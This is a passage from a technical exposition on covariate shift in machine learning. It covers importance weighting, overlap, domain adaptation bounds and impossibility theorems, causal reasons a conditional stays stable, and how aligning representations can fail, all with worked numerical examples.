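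1. For a candidate f and a rival g from the class, keep only the training examples on which their predictions differ by at least 3ε.
2. On those examples, add up the squared error of f minus the squared error of g.
3. Score f by its worst result against any rival, and choose the candidate with the best score.

In the example with two predictors, f̄ and the other predictor differ by only 0.1 on 96% of the inputs, so the filter discards them. On the remaining 4%, f̄ clearly outperforms the other predictor. In general, the deployment error is at most 17ε² plus a term proportional to C/n. The largest weight no longer multiplies the misfit, but it still multiplies the amount of data required. The guarantee improves on the worst case of least squares only if C exceeds 17, and the algorithm does not appear to be computationally tractable. The paper does not establish how often amplification happens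 in practice.

The result matters for reinforcement learning, where nobody can compute the weights in advance. An agent often uses regression on logged experience to learn a value function, which predicts the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. It then takes the actions with the highest predicted values. The new policy visits different states than the old one did, and which ones it visits depends on the result of the regression. In the standard analysis, the reward lost to misfit grows like ε√C/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards and C now bounds the density ratio for every policy under consideration. Disagreement-based regression removes the √C, which is a factor of 10 if C is 100, but it requires strong coverage of the state space. Under a weaker condition that only limits how much value-function errors grow from the logged data to the new policy,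 earlier lower bounds imply that amplification is unavoidable.

### Weights in deep networks

Deep networks usually have enough parameters to fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether importance weights still have any effect on such networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs for 1,000 passes over the data, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases.

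The usual loss explains a good deal of this. A network that can get every training example right need not trade one off against another. Cross-entropy loss falls roughly like e^(−m), where m is the margin by which an example is right, so training can always reduce the loss further by scaling up the parameters, and the margins keep growing. Since

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)},$$

a weight of w amounts to subtracting log w from the margin. For a weight of 256 that is about 5.5, a lot when margins are small and very little once they are large. For linear networks on separable data, earlier theory had already shown that the boundary converges to the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the training points lie and not on their weights.

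The finding has limits. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. BERT took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle under the more extreme weights. Practitioners normally fine-tune it for three or four, so the weights would still have had an effect in ordinary use. Removing examples of one class also changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. Byrd and Lipton set the weights by class, as one would for label shift. They did not test weights based on input density, although the argument about margins applies to any fixed weights.

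Later work mostly confirmed that the effect of the weights fades during training, but disagreed about the cause. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading formally through the solutions that gradient descent favours, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reproduced the original finding. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase in which the weights have an effect. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the fading to the loss function rather than the number of parameters. If the loss falls like a power of the margin, a weight rescales the margin by a constant factor, which matters however large the margin gets. With such a loss, weighted training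 beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

### Large pretrained models

It is still unclear whether large pretrained models make weighting unnecessary, and most of the recent evidence is indirect. The most direct evidence comes from tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are transformers that take a whole labelled table as input and predict the outcomes of new rows without further training. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes how pretraining draws the table and the new rows from the same distribution, so the model is trained on tasks without shift.

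*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested two such models on 14 datasets with distribution shift and found accuracy losses ranging from negligible to catastrophic. It did not isolate covariate shift, so some of those losses may come from a change in how the labels depend on the inputs. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that TabPFN scored 79.6 on average over three datasets but 66.8 on the subpopulation where it did worst. A newer version, TabPFN-3.5, scored 67.1 on the same measure. Two forms of adaptation raised the older model's worst-subpopulation score to 71.1 and 77.2 with almost no change in the average, so at least part of the gap was avoidable.

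Users of these models cannot simply add weights. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026), no released TabPFN model supported weights as of November 2026. The paper presents what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first model pretrained to use them.

Results in other studies are mixed. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), reweighting whole pretraining tasks produced small gains under large shifts in one family of distributions and practically none in another. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), weighting examples during language model fine-tuning helped or hurt depending on how the method accounted for the optimiser, but those weights were not density ratios.

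Weighting can make predictions worse when the model is flexible and the shift is moderate. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) predicted students' maths scores with BART, a flexible ensemble of regression trees, and no weighting scheme matched the unweighted model. With raw weights on all covariates, the prediction intervals contained only 38% of the true scores. The best scheme used only covariates that helped to predict the outcome, and its intervals contained 89%, still fewer than the unweighted model's.

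Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that a shift in an irrelevant covariate changes the weights and adds variance without correcting anything. They train a network to compress the inputs into a few features, then compute the weights from those features. On six datasets, this method had the highest mean accuracy of four variants, which suggests that a good representation and weighting can complement each other. However, if the compression loses predictive information, the distribution of the output given the compressed features may differ between training and deployment.

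### What flexibility cannot supply

Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to make modern problems "approximately" well-specified. If so, weights should rarely matter. Replacing the line with a quadratic did remove the problem, which supports their argument. But by the result of Amortila and colleagues, a misfit of ε is harmless only if Cε² is small too, and C can be very large. Flexible classes can also be wrong, for example when the class contains only smooth functions and the true relationship has a jump (*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, 2023). Ge and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 result by Cong Ma, Reese Pathak and Martin Wainwright on kernel regression, a flexible method. Unweighted fitting with a suitable penalty is optimal there if the weights are bounded, but it can be suboptimal if only their mean square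 is finite.

A more basic difficulty is that a flexible model's predictions depend mostly on nearby data. With 20 training examples in the proportions of the table, two lie at x = 2, and the quadratic's prediction there is the average of their labels. If the labels contain noise, the expected deployment error above the noise is about twice what 20 examples from deployment would give. Weighting doesn't help, because it leaves that average unchanged. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of covariates. At the classical rate for flexible regression, the error shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for a function of smoothness s in d covariates, so with s = 2 and d = 10, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* shows that a transformer can attain this rate under suitable conditions.

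If the training data no longer includes x = 2, every quadratic of the form cx² + (1 − c)x fits the remaining points perfectly and predicts 2 + 2c at x = 2, which can be any number. Gradient descent started from zero converges to c = ½, which gives a prediction of 3, but the true value is 4. A larger model class would only add more curves that fit equally well. The one-parameter model y = cx² would correctly predict 4 after training on the single point x = 1, but only because whoever chose it already knew the shape of the curve.

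## Overlap between training and deployment inputs

The covariate shift assumption was true in the last example, but overlap was missing, because the training data contained no input at x = 2. Overlap is harder to satisfy with more covariates.

### Support, overlap and bounded weights

The support of a distribution is the set of points whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. If a hospital treats patients of all ages from 18 to 90, that range is the support of its age distribution. Stated formally, overlap requires, for every set A of inputs,

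$$P_{dep}(X\in A)>0\ \Rightarrow\ P_{tr}(X\in A)>0$$

This condition is slightly stronger than requiring the deployment support to lie inside the training support. Suppose the hospital records age as a continuous quantity, while a software fault in the town records every patient's age as exactly 50. The value 50 lies well inside the hospital's range, but a hospital patient has zero probability of being exactly 50, so no finite importance weights can turn the hospital's distribution into the town's.

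A bounded density ratio is an even stronger condition. It means that no importance weight exceeds some number M, so the mean squared weight d₂ is also at most M.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, mention two other names for overlap: absolute continuity in measure theory and positivity in causal inference. They note that some studies exclude mismatched supports simply by assuming one of these conditions.

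### Inputs that never occur in training

Formally, the training conditional is any function P_tr(y|x) that gives the right joint probability over every set B of inputs:

$$P_{tr}(Y=y,\,X\in B)=\int_B P_{tr}(y\mid x)\,p_{tr}(x)\,dx$$

If training inputs never fall in some region Z, then p_tr is zero there, and changing P_tr(y|x) on Z does not change the training distribution. One can therefore choose P_tr(y|x) on Z to match any deployment labels, so the covariate shift assumption does not restrict what those labels can be.

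The assumption can be read as a claim that human biology, and therefore the risk at age 95, is the same in both places, even if the hospital has never treated anyone that old. That claim may well be true, but the hospital's records contain no evidence of how high the risk is.

One can still bound the deployment error when some inputs fall outside the training support. Suppose that 5% of the town's patients are over 90 and that the hospital has never treated such a patient. Another 30% are young, with an error rate of 5% as before, and 65% are old, with an error rate of 30%. These two groups contribute 0.30 × 5% + 0.65 × 30% = 21% to the deployment error. The error rate among the over-90s could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the deployment error lies between 21% and 26%. The width of this interval equals the share of deployment inputs outside the training support, and more hospital records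 of the same kind would not narrow it.

The gap also undermines attempts to measure conditional shift. A 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues measures it as the average difference between the training and deployment labelling functions, |f_tr(x) − f_dep(x)|, taken over the training inputs or the deployment inputs, whichever average is smaller. A lemma in Chen and Xia's *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* shows that this quantity is ill-defined when the supports do not match. On the earlier curve y = x², for example, suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1 and the deployment inputs are 1 and 2, each with probability 1/2. The training distribution does not determine f_tr(2) and the deployment distribution does not determine f_dep(0), so either average can take any value from zero upwards.

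Their replacement compares pairs of inputs:

1. Match training inputs with deployment inputs so that partners are close together on average. The method for this, entropic optimal transport, adds a penalty for departing from random matching, which guarantees a unique answer.
2. For each pair, measure how far the label distribution at the training input is from the label distribution at its deployment partner.
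3. Average over the pairs.

In the example, one could match 0 with 1 and 1 with 2, or 0 with 2 and 1 with 1. Both matchings have an average distance of 1, so the penalty determines the weights and gives all four pairs equal weight. The measured shift is then (|0 − 1| + |0 − 4| + |1 − 1| + |1 − 4|)/4 = 2.

That number is unique but not zero, even though y = x² throughout. The new measure combines changes in the conditional with ordinary variation in the outcome between an input and its partner. It can therefore bound a model's error if the model and the loss change gradually, but a positive value does not refute the covariate shift assumption. Because computing it requires labels from deployment, it can only describe a shift that has already happened, not fill in the missing conditional beforehand.

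### Small shifts in many covariates

Even when the supports match perfectly, overlap can be too weak to be of any use. Suppose that the training inputs are k independent standard normal features and that deployment moves their mean by a vector m. The importance weight is

$$w(x)=\exp\left(m\cdot x-\tfrac12|m|^2\right)$$

Under the training distribution, m·x is normal with mean 0 and variance |m|², so the average of exp(2m·x) is exp(2|m|²). Therefore

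$$d_2=\mathbb{E}_{tr}[w(x)^2]=e^{2|m|^2-|m|^2}=e^{|m|^2}$$

If every feature moves by 0.1 standard deviations, |m|² is 0.01k, and d₂ grows exponentially with the number of features.

| Features | Mean squared weight | Accuracy of the best classifier at telling deployment inputs from training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 52% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 485 million | 99% |

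The shift would be barely noticeable in a plot of any single feature. With 1,000 features, though, 22,000 labelled examples have an effective sample size of about one under the large-sample formula.

A training sample can make overlap look better than it is. The inputs with the largest weights are so rare in training that a sample of 22,000 will almost certainly miss them, and the effective sample size computed from the observed weights will typically be several dozen. About a fifth of deployment inputs lie further along the direction of the shift than any of those 22,000 training inputs. Overlap holds formally because both densities are positive everywhere, but the sample contains no training inputs near that fifth to reweight.

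The value of d₂ depends on how the features correlate. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1 and all 1,000 features move in the same direction, d₂ is only 1.1, because the features often vary together in training. If half of them move up and half move down, d₂ rises to about 67,000, because that pattern is rarer in training than it would be if the features were independent.

The reverse argument, from d₂ to the size of the shifts, does not require normal distributions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of any linear combination of covariates can move by at most √(d₂ − 1) of its training standard deviations. For k uncorrelated covariates, each measured in its own standard deviations, the squared shifts in their means therefore sum to at most d₂ − 1. If no weight exceeds 10, the typical shift is at most 0.095 standard deviations with 1,000 covariates and 0.03 with 10,000. In *Overlap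 in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, Alexander D'Amour, Peng Ding and colleagues (2021) derived bounds of this kind for causal inference, where the comparison is between treated and untreated people. They point out that researchers add covariates to make it more plausible that they have accounted for every relevant difference between the groups, but that these additions make overlap harder to satisfy. Covariate shift involves the same trade-off. Adding the number of cigarettes a day to smoking status made a stable conditional more plausible, but every added covariate is another way for the training and deployment populations to differ.

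### A bound that does not use weights

Importance weights compare the two distributions input by input, which may be more detail than a simple hypothesis class needs. Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, compare them only on sets of inputs where two members of the class disagree. For binary labels and any h in the class H, their bound is

$$R_{dep}(h)\le R_{tr}(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda$$

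The divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest difference, over all pairs h and h′ in H, between the probability that they disagree in training and the probability that they disagree in deployment. The last term is the joint error of the best single hypothesis:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\,[R_{tr}(h)+R_{dep}(h)]$$

The proof takes three steps. Let h\* be the hypothesis that attains λ.

1. If h is wrong on an input, then either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_dep(h) is at most R_dep(h\*) plus the probability that h and h\* disagree in deployment.
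2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree in deployment at most ½d_HΔH more often than in training.
3. Whenever they disagree in training, one of them is wrong. So they disagree there with probability at most R_tr(h) + R_tr(h\*).

Adding these up gives the bound. No step assumes a stable conditional or any overlap.

This generality makes the bound loose. Suppose that 5% of young patients and 30% of old patients suffer complications, that H contains only the four rules that depend on age group alone, and that the hospital uses the rule that predicts no complications for anyone. Its error is 7.5% at the hospital and 22.5% in the town. The share of old patients rises from 10% to 70%, so half the divergence is 60 points. The hospital's rule also has the lowest combined error of any rule in H, so λ is 7.5% + 22.5% = 30%. The bound therefore limits the deployment error to at most 7.5%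 + 60% + 30% = 97.5%, whereas exact weights would give 22.5%.

The hospital can estimate the training error from its own labelled records and the divergence from unlabelled inputs alone. Estimating the divergence means finding the pair h, h′ whose disagreements best separate the two sets of inputs, much as the classifier method for estimating weights tells them apart. If the two error rates of that separation add up to e, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − e). This estimate needs a lot of data. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an allowance for sampling error that depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each side, the allowance is still about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. A richer class raises the allowance and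 can also raise the divergence itself. In one of the survey's illustrations, a linear classifier finds no difference between two intermingled samples, while a nonlinear one separates them fairly well.

λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, because it includes R_dep, the error against deployment labels. Under the covariate shift assumption, R_dep can be estimated by reweighting the labelled training data, given overlap and good weights, but the same method can estimate the deployment error of h directly, which makes the bound unnecessary. Without deployment labels, a small λ is therefore an assumption. Lowering the divergence does not make this assumption safer, because training a network to make the two sets of inputs look alike can raise λ.

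Ben-David et al. work out how best to combine training data with a small number of deployment labels. Ignoring constants, their bound is lowest when the training data is dropped altogether once the number of deployment labels exceeds the VC dimension divided by the square of the total discrepancy. The total discrepancy is ½d_HΔH + λ plus sampling error. For a VC dimension of 10 and a discrepancy of 0.3, the threshold is about 110 labels.

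### Two impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either a small divergence or a small λ, whatever the algorithm and however many labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs it receives. Each proof builds two situations that produce the same data but require opposite predictions. The simplest versions use a class of threshold rules, which predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 at or above it.

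For the theorem that covariate shift with a small divergence is not enough, the construction is as follows:

1. Space 2,000 points evenly along a line and number them from 0 to 1,999.
2. Draw training inputs from the odd-numbered points, all of which have the label 0.
3. Draw deployment inputs from the even-numbered points. In case A they all have the label 1, and in case B they all have the label 0.

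Suppose that training uses the odd points from 1 to 2,000 and deployment uses the even points. The odd points have label 0 in both of two cases, while the even points have label 1 in case A and label 0 in case B. The covariate shift assumption holds in both cases because a single labelling function covers all 2,000 points. Half the divergence is only 0.001, because any interval contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even points. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it must produce the same classifier. On every even point, that classifier is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its two deployment error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or higher. More data would only confirm that odd points have label 0. The lowest combined training and deployment error that any threshold rule can achieve, λ, is 0.999 in case A, where the labels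 alternate, and zero in case B, but the algorithm cannot tell from the data which case applies.

For the theorem that covariate shift with a small λ is not enough, deployment has to concentrate on a region that is rare in training:

1. Spread 97% of the training inputs between 0 and 0.97, with the label 1, and 2% between 0.97 and 0.99, with the label 0.
2. Put a fine grid of points between 0.99 and 1. The last 1% of training inputs fall on the odd-numbered grid points, with the label 1.
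3. Draw all deployment inputs from the even-numbered grid points. In case A they have the label 1, and in case B they have the label 0.

In case A, predicting 1 everywhere is wrong on 2% of training inputs and on no deployment inputs. In case B, a cut-off at 0.97 is wrong on 1% of training inputs and on no deployment inputs. So λ is at most 0.02 in both cases. The two cases again produce the same data, and every classifier misclassifies at least half of the deployment inputs in one of them.

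Reweighting does not help here. An algorithm that gives most of the weight to training inputs above 0.99 will predict 1 everywhere, which is perfect in case A and wrong every time in case B. An unweighted algorithm will choose the cut-off at 0.97, with the opposite result. Ben-David and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to warn that reweighting can turn a perfect classifier into a useless one. In their failing example, the conditional distribution changes between training and deployment, whereas on the grid it stays the same and the failure comes from the lack of overlap.

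The algorithm still fails if overlap is restored only in the formal sense. If the even-numbered points have a combined training probability of one in a billion, a million training examples will almost certainly contain none of them, and the weights on those points will average a billion.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting", because a small divergence and a small λ together guarantee success without it, and it cannot replace either one. This conclusion depends on comparing the inputs by the divergence, which barely distinguishes odd points from even ones. If the weights are known and bounded, the assumption matters, because the reweighting identity fails without it.

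### Bounded weights that nobody knows

Estimating the weights can be prohibitively expensive even when they are small. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a setting that could hardly be more favourable. The covariate shift assumption holds, no importance weight exceeds 2, the divergence is zero, and the class contains only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", one of which is perfect in deployment. A single deployment label would settle which. Without one, as Redko and colleagues report the theorem, an algorithm that is to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ is below ½, needs a combined number of labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs of at least

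$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With 64 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 3.3 billion.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the training inputs are drawn uniformly from all possible inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0 with no discernible pattern. Deployment uses only the inputs labelled 1 or only those labelled 0. To find out which, an algorithm needs an input that appears in both the labelled training sample and the unlabelled deployment sample. As with shared birthdays, such a match becomes likely only when the sample sizes reach roughly the square root of the number of possible inputs. The algorithm needs this many samples to learn the weights. If it already knew them, it would need just one training example with a weight of 2, because every deployment input has the same label as that example.

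Unlabelled deployment inputs can also be necessary. In one example, the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, their labels are 1, 0 and 1, and the algorithm must choose a rule that predicts one label below a cut-off and the other above it. No such rule fits all three points. Training uses each point a third of the time, and deployment uses 0 and one of the outer points, half the time each. The weights never exceed 1.5, and a perfect rule exists for either version of deployment. But an algorithm that doesn't know which outer point deployment uses can be wrong half the time, however many labelled training examples it has. Redko and colleagues describe a two-stage remedy, which first trains any accurate classifier, with no restriction on its form, then uses it to label deployment inputs and fits the simple rule to those.

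### Smoothness and structure

Both constructions are worst cases, since real outcomes seldom flip back and forth between neighbouring inputs. A smoothness assumption excludes them. If the labelling function is L-Lipschitz, two outcomes never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. With L = 5, inputs with different labels are at least 0.2 apart. On a grid with a spacing of 0.001, an even-numbered point must then have the same label as its odd-numbered neighbours, so only one of the two cases remains possible. Under smoothness, overlap doesn't have to hold at every point, as long as every neighbourhood that deployment inputs reach also contains a fair share of training inputs.

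A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, can exploit this without any deployment inputs at all. Redko and colleagues report a 2012 result for deterministic L-Lipschitz labels and d covariates scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If no neighbourhood is more than M times as common in deployment as in training, the expected deployment error after m training examples is at most of the order

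$$4LM\sqrt d\;m^{-1/(d+1)}$$

So learning is possible in principle, but the number of examples needed for the guarantee grows quickly with d. With L = 5 and M = 2, guaranteeing an error of 10% takes 180 million examples with two covariates and about 10³⁴ with ten. Much of this requirement, but not all of it, comes from looseness in the bound. Ben-David and Urner also prove a lower bound for L-Lipschitz labels, in the same favourable setting of small weights and zero divergence. For L = 5 and ε = δ = 0.1, any algorithm needs at least about 6,000 examples, labelled and unlabelled combined, with 10 covariates, and about 47 million with 20.

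Unlabelled data can replace most of the labelled examples otherwise needed. An algorithm by Ben-David and Urner divides the input space into small boxes and discards every training example whose box contains no deployment input. From a given class of rules, it then picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the remaining examples. The algorithm assumes that labels are constant within a distance γ of any deployment input and that the class contains a rule with the same property. The number of labelled examples needed then depends on the VC dimension and the weights, much as in ordinary learning. The number of unlabelled inputs needed grows with the number of boxes, which is (√d/γ)^d for d covariates. For γ = 0.2, there are 50 boxes with two covariates and about a trillion with ten.

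Beyond the edge of the training data, assuming that a curve is smooth only limits its value to a range. If all that is known is that the curve passes through 1 at x = 1 and its slope stays between −4 and 4, its value at x = 2 could be anything from −3 to 5. A system can avoid guessing by declining to answer for inputs in this region.

Stronger assumptions about the form of the relationship help much more. In the example with 1,000 independent normal features, a correct linear model would need only about 1% more examples than it would without the shift, by the formula of Ge and colleagues, although weighting reduces the effective sample size of 22,000 examples to about one. The weaker assumption that the relationship is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, would still make the problem far easier, because the training data would have to cover the range of each feature but not every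 combination of values. If only ten of the features affect the outcome and the modeler knows which ten, computing the weights from those features alone lowers the mean squared weight from 22,000 to 1.1.

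## Why the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes

Reweighting, overlap and a good model class give a guarantee only if P(Y|X) is the same in training and deployment. The usual argument that it will be the same is causal, because if X causes Y through a mechanism that stays the same, changing how often each input occurs should not change what each input leads to.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

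Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, set out this argument for a single cause C and a single effect E:

$$E=\varphi(C,N_E)$$

Here φ is a function and N_E is noise, which is everything else that influences E. Together, φ and the noise distribution determine P(E|C), which Schölkopf and colleagues call the mechanism. They assume that the noise is independent of the cause, which rules out a hidden factor that influences both. They also assume that P(E|C) contains no information about P(C), so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the RNA copied from their genes. The basic splicing machinery may have stayed the same through evolution while genomes changed, so a model that predicts splicing from the genetic sequence might also work for another species.

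When X causes Y, a change in P(X) alone gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), which is the argument for assuming covariate shift. But that is weaker than evidence that P(Y|X) stayed the same. For example, a hospital can get older patients, which changes P(X), and in the same year adopt a new treatment, which can change P(Y|X).

In an anticausal problem, the model predicts the cause from its effects. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Diagnosis is similar, because the disease causes the symptoms. The stable mechanism is now P(X|Y), and by Bayes' rule

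$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

P(Y|X) therefore depends on how common the disease is, as in the earlier example of a flu epidemic. It also changes when the symptoms change. If 10% of patients still have flu but a new strain makes only 60% of them cough instead of 90%, the chance that a coughing patient has flu falls from 50% to 40%. Unless the symptoms identify the disease with certainty, almost anything that changes the inputs also changes P(Y|X).

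According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), the distribution of outcomes given inputs should stay the same only when the inputs cause the outcome. This is a serious restriction because many machine learning classifiers predict causes from effects, as *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The restriction seems less serious for tabular data about people. In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues count 11 of 16 benchmark datasets in which the inputs cause the outcome. In the other five, only a minority of the inputs are effects of the outcome.

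Semi-supervised learning uses extra unlabelled inputs to improve an estimate of P(Y|X). According to the theory, these inputs can help in an anticausal problem, where Y causes X, but should not help when X causes Y, because P(X) then contains no information about P(Y|X). Schölkopf and colleagues found that the results of three earlier benchmark studies agreed with this prediction, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* reports similar results for language tasks. This evidence supports the idea that mechanisms and inputs are independent, but it does not show whether P(Y|X) stays the same in a new environment, because semi-supervised learning takes all its data from one distribution.

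### A factor missing from the inputs

The causal argument excludes hidden factors, but most datasets leave out something that matters. Take one fixed input x, such as a 70-year-old with a particular blood pressure, and suppose that the hospital does not record kidney disease. With invented numbers, patients with this input have a 20% risk of complications if their kidneys are healthy and an 80% risk if they are not. Writing u for the hidden factor,

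$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_u P(Y=1\mid x,u)\,P(u\mid x)$$

Kidney disease affects 10% of these patients at the hospital and 70% in the town where it deploys the model:

$$\text{training: } 0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.26$$

$$\text{deployment: } 0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.8=0.62$$

Kidney disease is equally dangerous in both places, so no mechanism has changed. Yet a model that has learned the hospital's 26% complication rate for input x is off by 36 percentage points in the town, and more hospital records would only confirm the 26%. Importance weights cannot correct the error, because every patient with input x gets the same weight, which leaves the share with complications at 26%. If input x is also equally common in both places, unlabelled data from the town would show nothing unusual about it.

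In the notation of Schölkopf and colleagues, kidney disease is part of the noise N_E. The function φ is the same in the town, but the noise has a different distribution.

Recording kidney disease would solve the problem, because the risk is 20% without it and 80% with it in both places. Recording a proxy for it would help partially. Suppose a urine test is positive for 90% of these patients with kidney disease and 10% of those without. Among patients who test positive, the risk is 50% at the hospital and 77% in the town. Among those who test negative, it is 21% and 32%. In the town, a model that includes the test is off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 36 without it.

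Reddy and colleagues argue that stand-ins of this kind explain why an earlier benchmark study found that models using all the covariates did better than models restricted to causal ones. If causes make a conditional stable, the restricted models should transfer best. In their own tests, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had an average accuracy of 69.9% in new environments when it used only clearly causal covariates and 77.0% when it used all of them. The loss of accuracy from the old environments to the new ones also shrank, from 11.3 points to 8.2. Most of the improvement came from "arguably causal" covariates, since adding only those raised accuracy to 76.7%. The clearly causal set may have left out real causes, so these results are weak evidence for stand-ins.

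A hidden factor can reverse the apparent direction of a relationship. Reddy and colleagues simulated several environments in which Y rises with X, while a hidden factor differs across environments. A linear regression on the pooled data showed Y falling as X rises, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed for transfer to new environments gave similar results. When the regression also included summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean, it recovered the right direction, because those statistics partly revealed the hidden factor.

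Adding covariates can also make a stable relationship unstable. Suppose a model predicts flu from recent contact with infected people, which is a cause of flu, and this relationship is stable. Coughing, a symptom, is then added to the inputs. If cough medicine is more common in deployment than in training, the chance of flu given both contact and a cough changes, even though the chance given contact alone does not.

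### Shorter descriptions of the same input

As in the smoking example, the covariate shift assumption can hold for a full description of the input and fail for a shorter one. In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Dirk Tasche works out when a reduced description T(X) inherits the assumption from the full description X. It does so for every deployment distribution with overlap if and only if

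$$P_{tr}(Y\mid T(X))=P_{tr}(Y\mid X)$$

Statisticians call such a T sufficient, which here means that once T(x) is known, the rest of x adds nothing to the prediction.

The relationship between inputs and outcomes can change because P(Y=1|T=t) averages the risk over all the inputs x that the reduction maps to t. If those inputs all have the same risk, the average does not depend on how common each of them is. Otherwise, a deployment distribution with a larger share of the riskier inputs has a higher average. Leaving out kidney disease merges inputs with a 20% risk and inputs with an 80% risk, so the average depends on how common kidney disease is among them. The relationship could still be the same in a town where kidney disease is as common, given the other inputs, as at the hospital.

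The true risk score, T(x) = P(Y=1|x), is a reduction that always satisfies the condition. A yes/no classification usually does not, and one of Tasche's examples illustrates the resulting error. In training, 30% of cases are positive, and a single covariate is normal with variance 1 in both classes, with mean 1.5 for positives and 0 for negatives. In deployment, the covariate is normal with mean 2.5 and variance 1.47, and P(Y|X) stays the same. The task is to estimate the share of positives in deployment, which is 76%.

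Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" when the probability of a positive exceeds one half. In training, 72% of the cases it labels "yes" and 17% of the cases it labels "no" are positives. In deployment, it labels 84% of cases "yes", so the training rates give an estimated share of positives of 0.84 × 72% + 0.16 × 17%, or about 63%. But the cases labeled "yes" now include more extreme inputs than in training, so more than 72% of them are positives.

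Users can check Tasche's condition on labelled training data, without any outcomes from deployment. He suggests using this check to reject representations with a "fatal flaw". But the check covers only information in the training data, so it cannot show that an unrecorded factor matters.

Unlike the covariate shift assumption, the label shift assumption still holds after every reduction T of the inputs. If P(X|Y) stays the same, so does P(T(X)|Y), because T(X) depends only on X.

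### When aligning representations breaks the conditional

Many methods for transferring a neural network to a new environment make its representations, the reduced descriptions it computes of its inputs, similar in training and deployment. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) does this with a second network that learns to tell training inputs from deployment inputs by their representations. Training adjusts the representations until the second network fails, while keeping the error on training labels low. The usual justification is the bound of Ben-David et al. on the deployment error. DANN reduces the training error and the divergence in that bound, but it does not limit λ, the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve in the two environments.

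Aligning the representations of training and deployment data can work well. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) cites results for a network trained on plain handwritten digits and used on digits overlaid with photographs. Accuracy was above 55% without alignment, above 80% with it, and above 95% when the network could learn from deployment labels.

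But Johansson and colleagues also give an example in which a perfectly aligned representation can get every deployment label wrong. Inputs are points in a square centred at the origin, labelled 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Training inputs fill the upper left and lower right quarters, and deployment inputs fill the other two. The representation must keep just one coordinate. Either coordinate has the same distribution in training and deployment, and either allows a rule with no training errors. However, the rule based on the horizontal coordinate mislabels every deployment input.

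- The vertical coordinate gives the rule "1 if above the middle", which is also perfect in deployment.
- The horizontal coordinate gives "1 if left of the middle", which is wrong on every deployment input.

Both choices score perfectly on what DANN measures, so we cannot tell from the data which is right. The full inputs satisfy the covariate shift assumption, but the horizontal coordinate alone does not. There is also no overlap, so no other method could distinguish the two cases without a further assumption.

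In an example by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, the alignment itself destroys a good solution:

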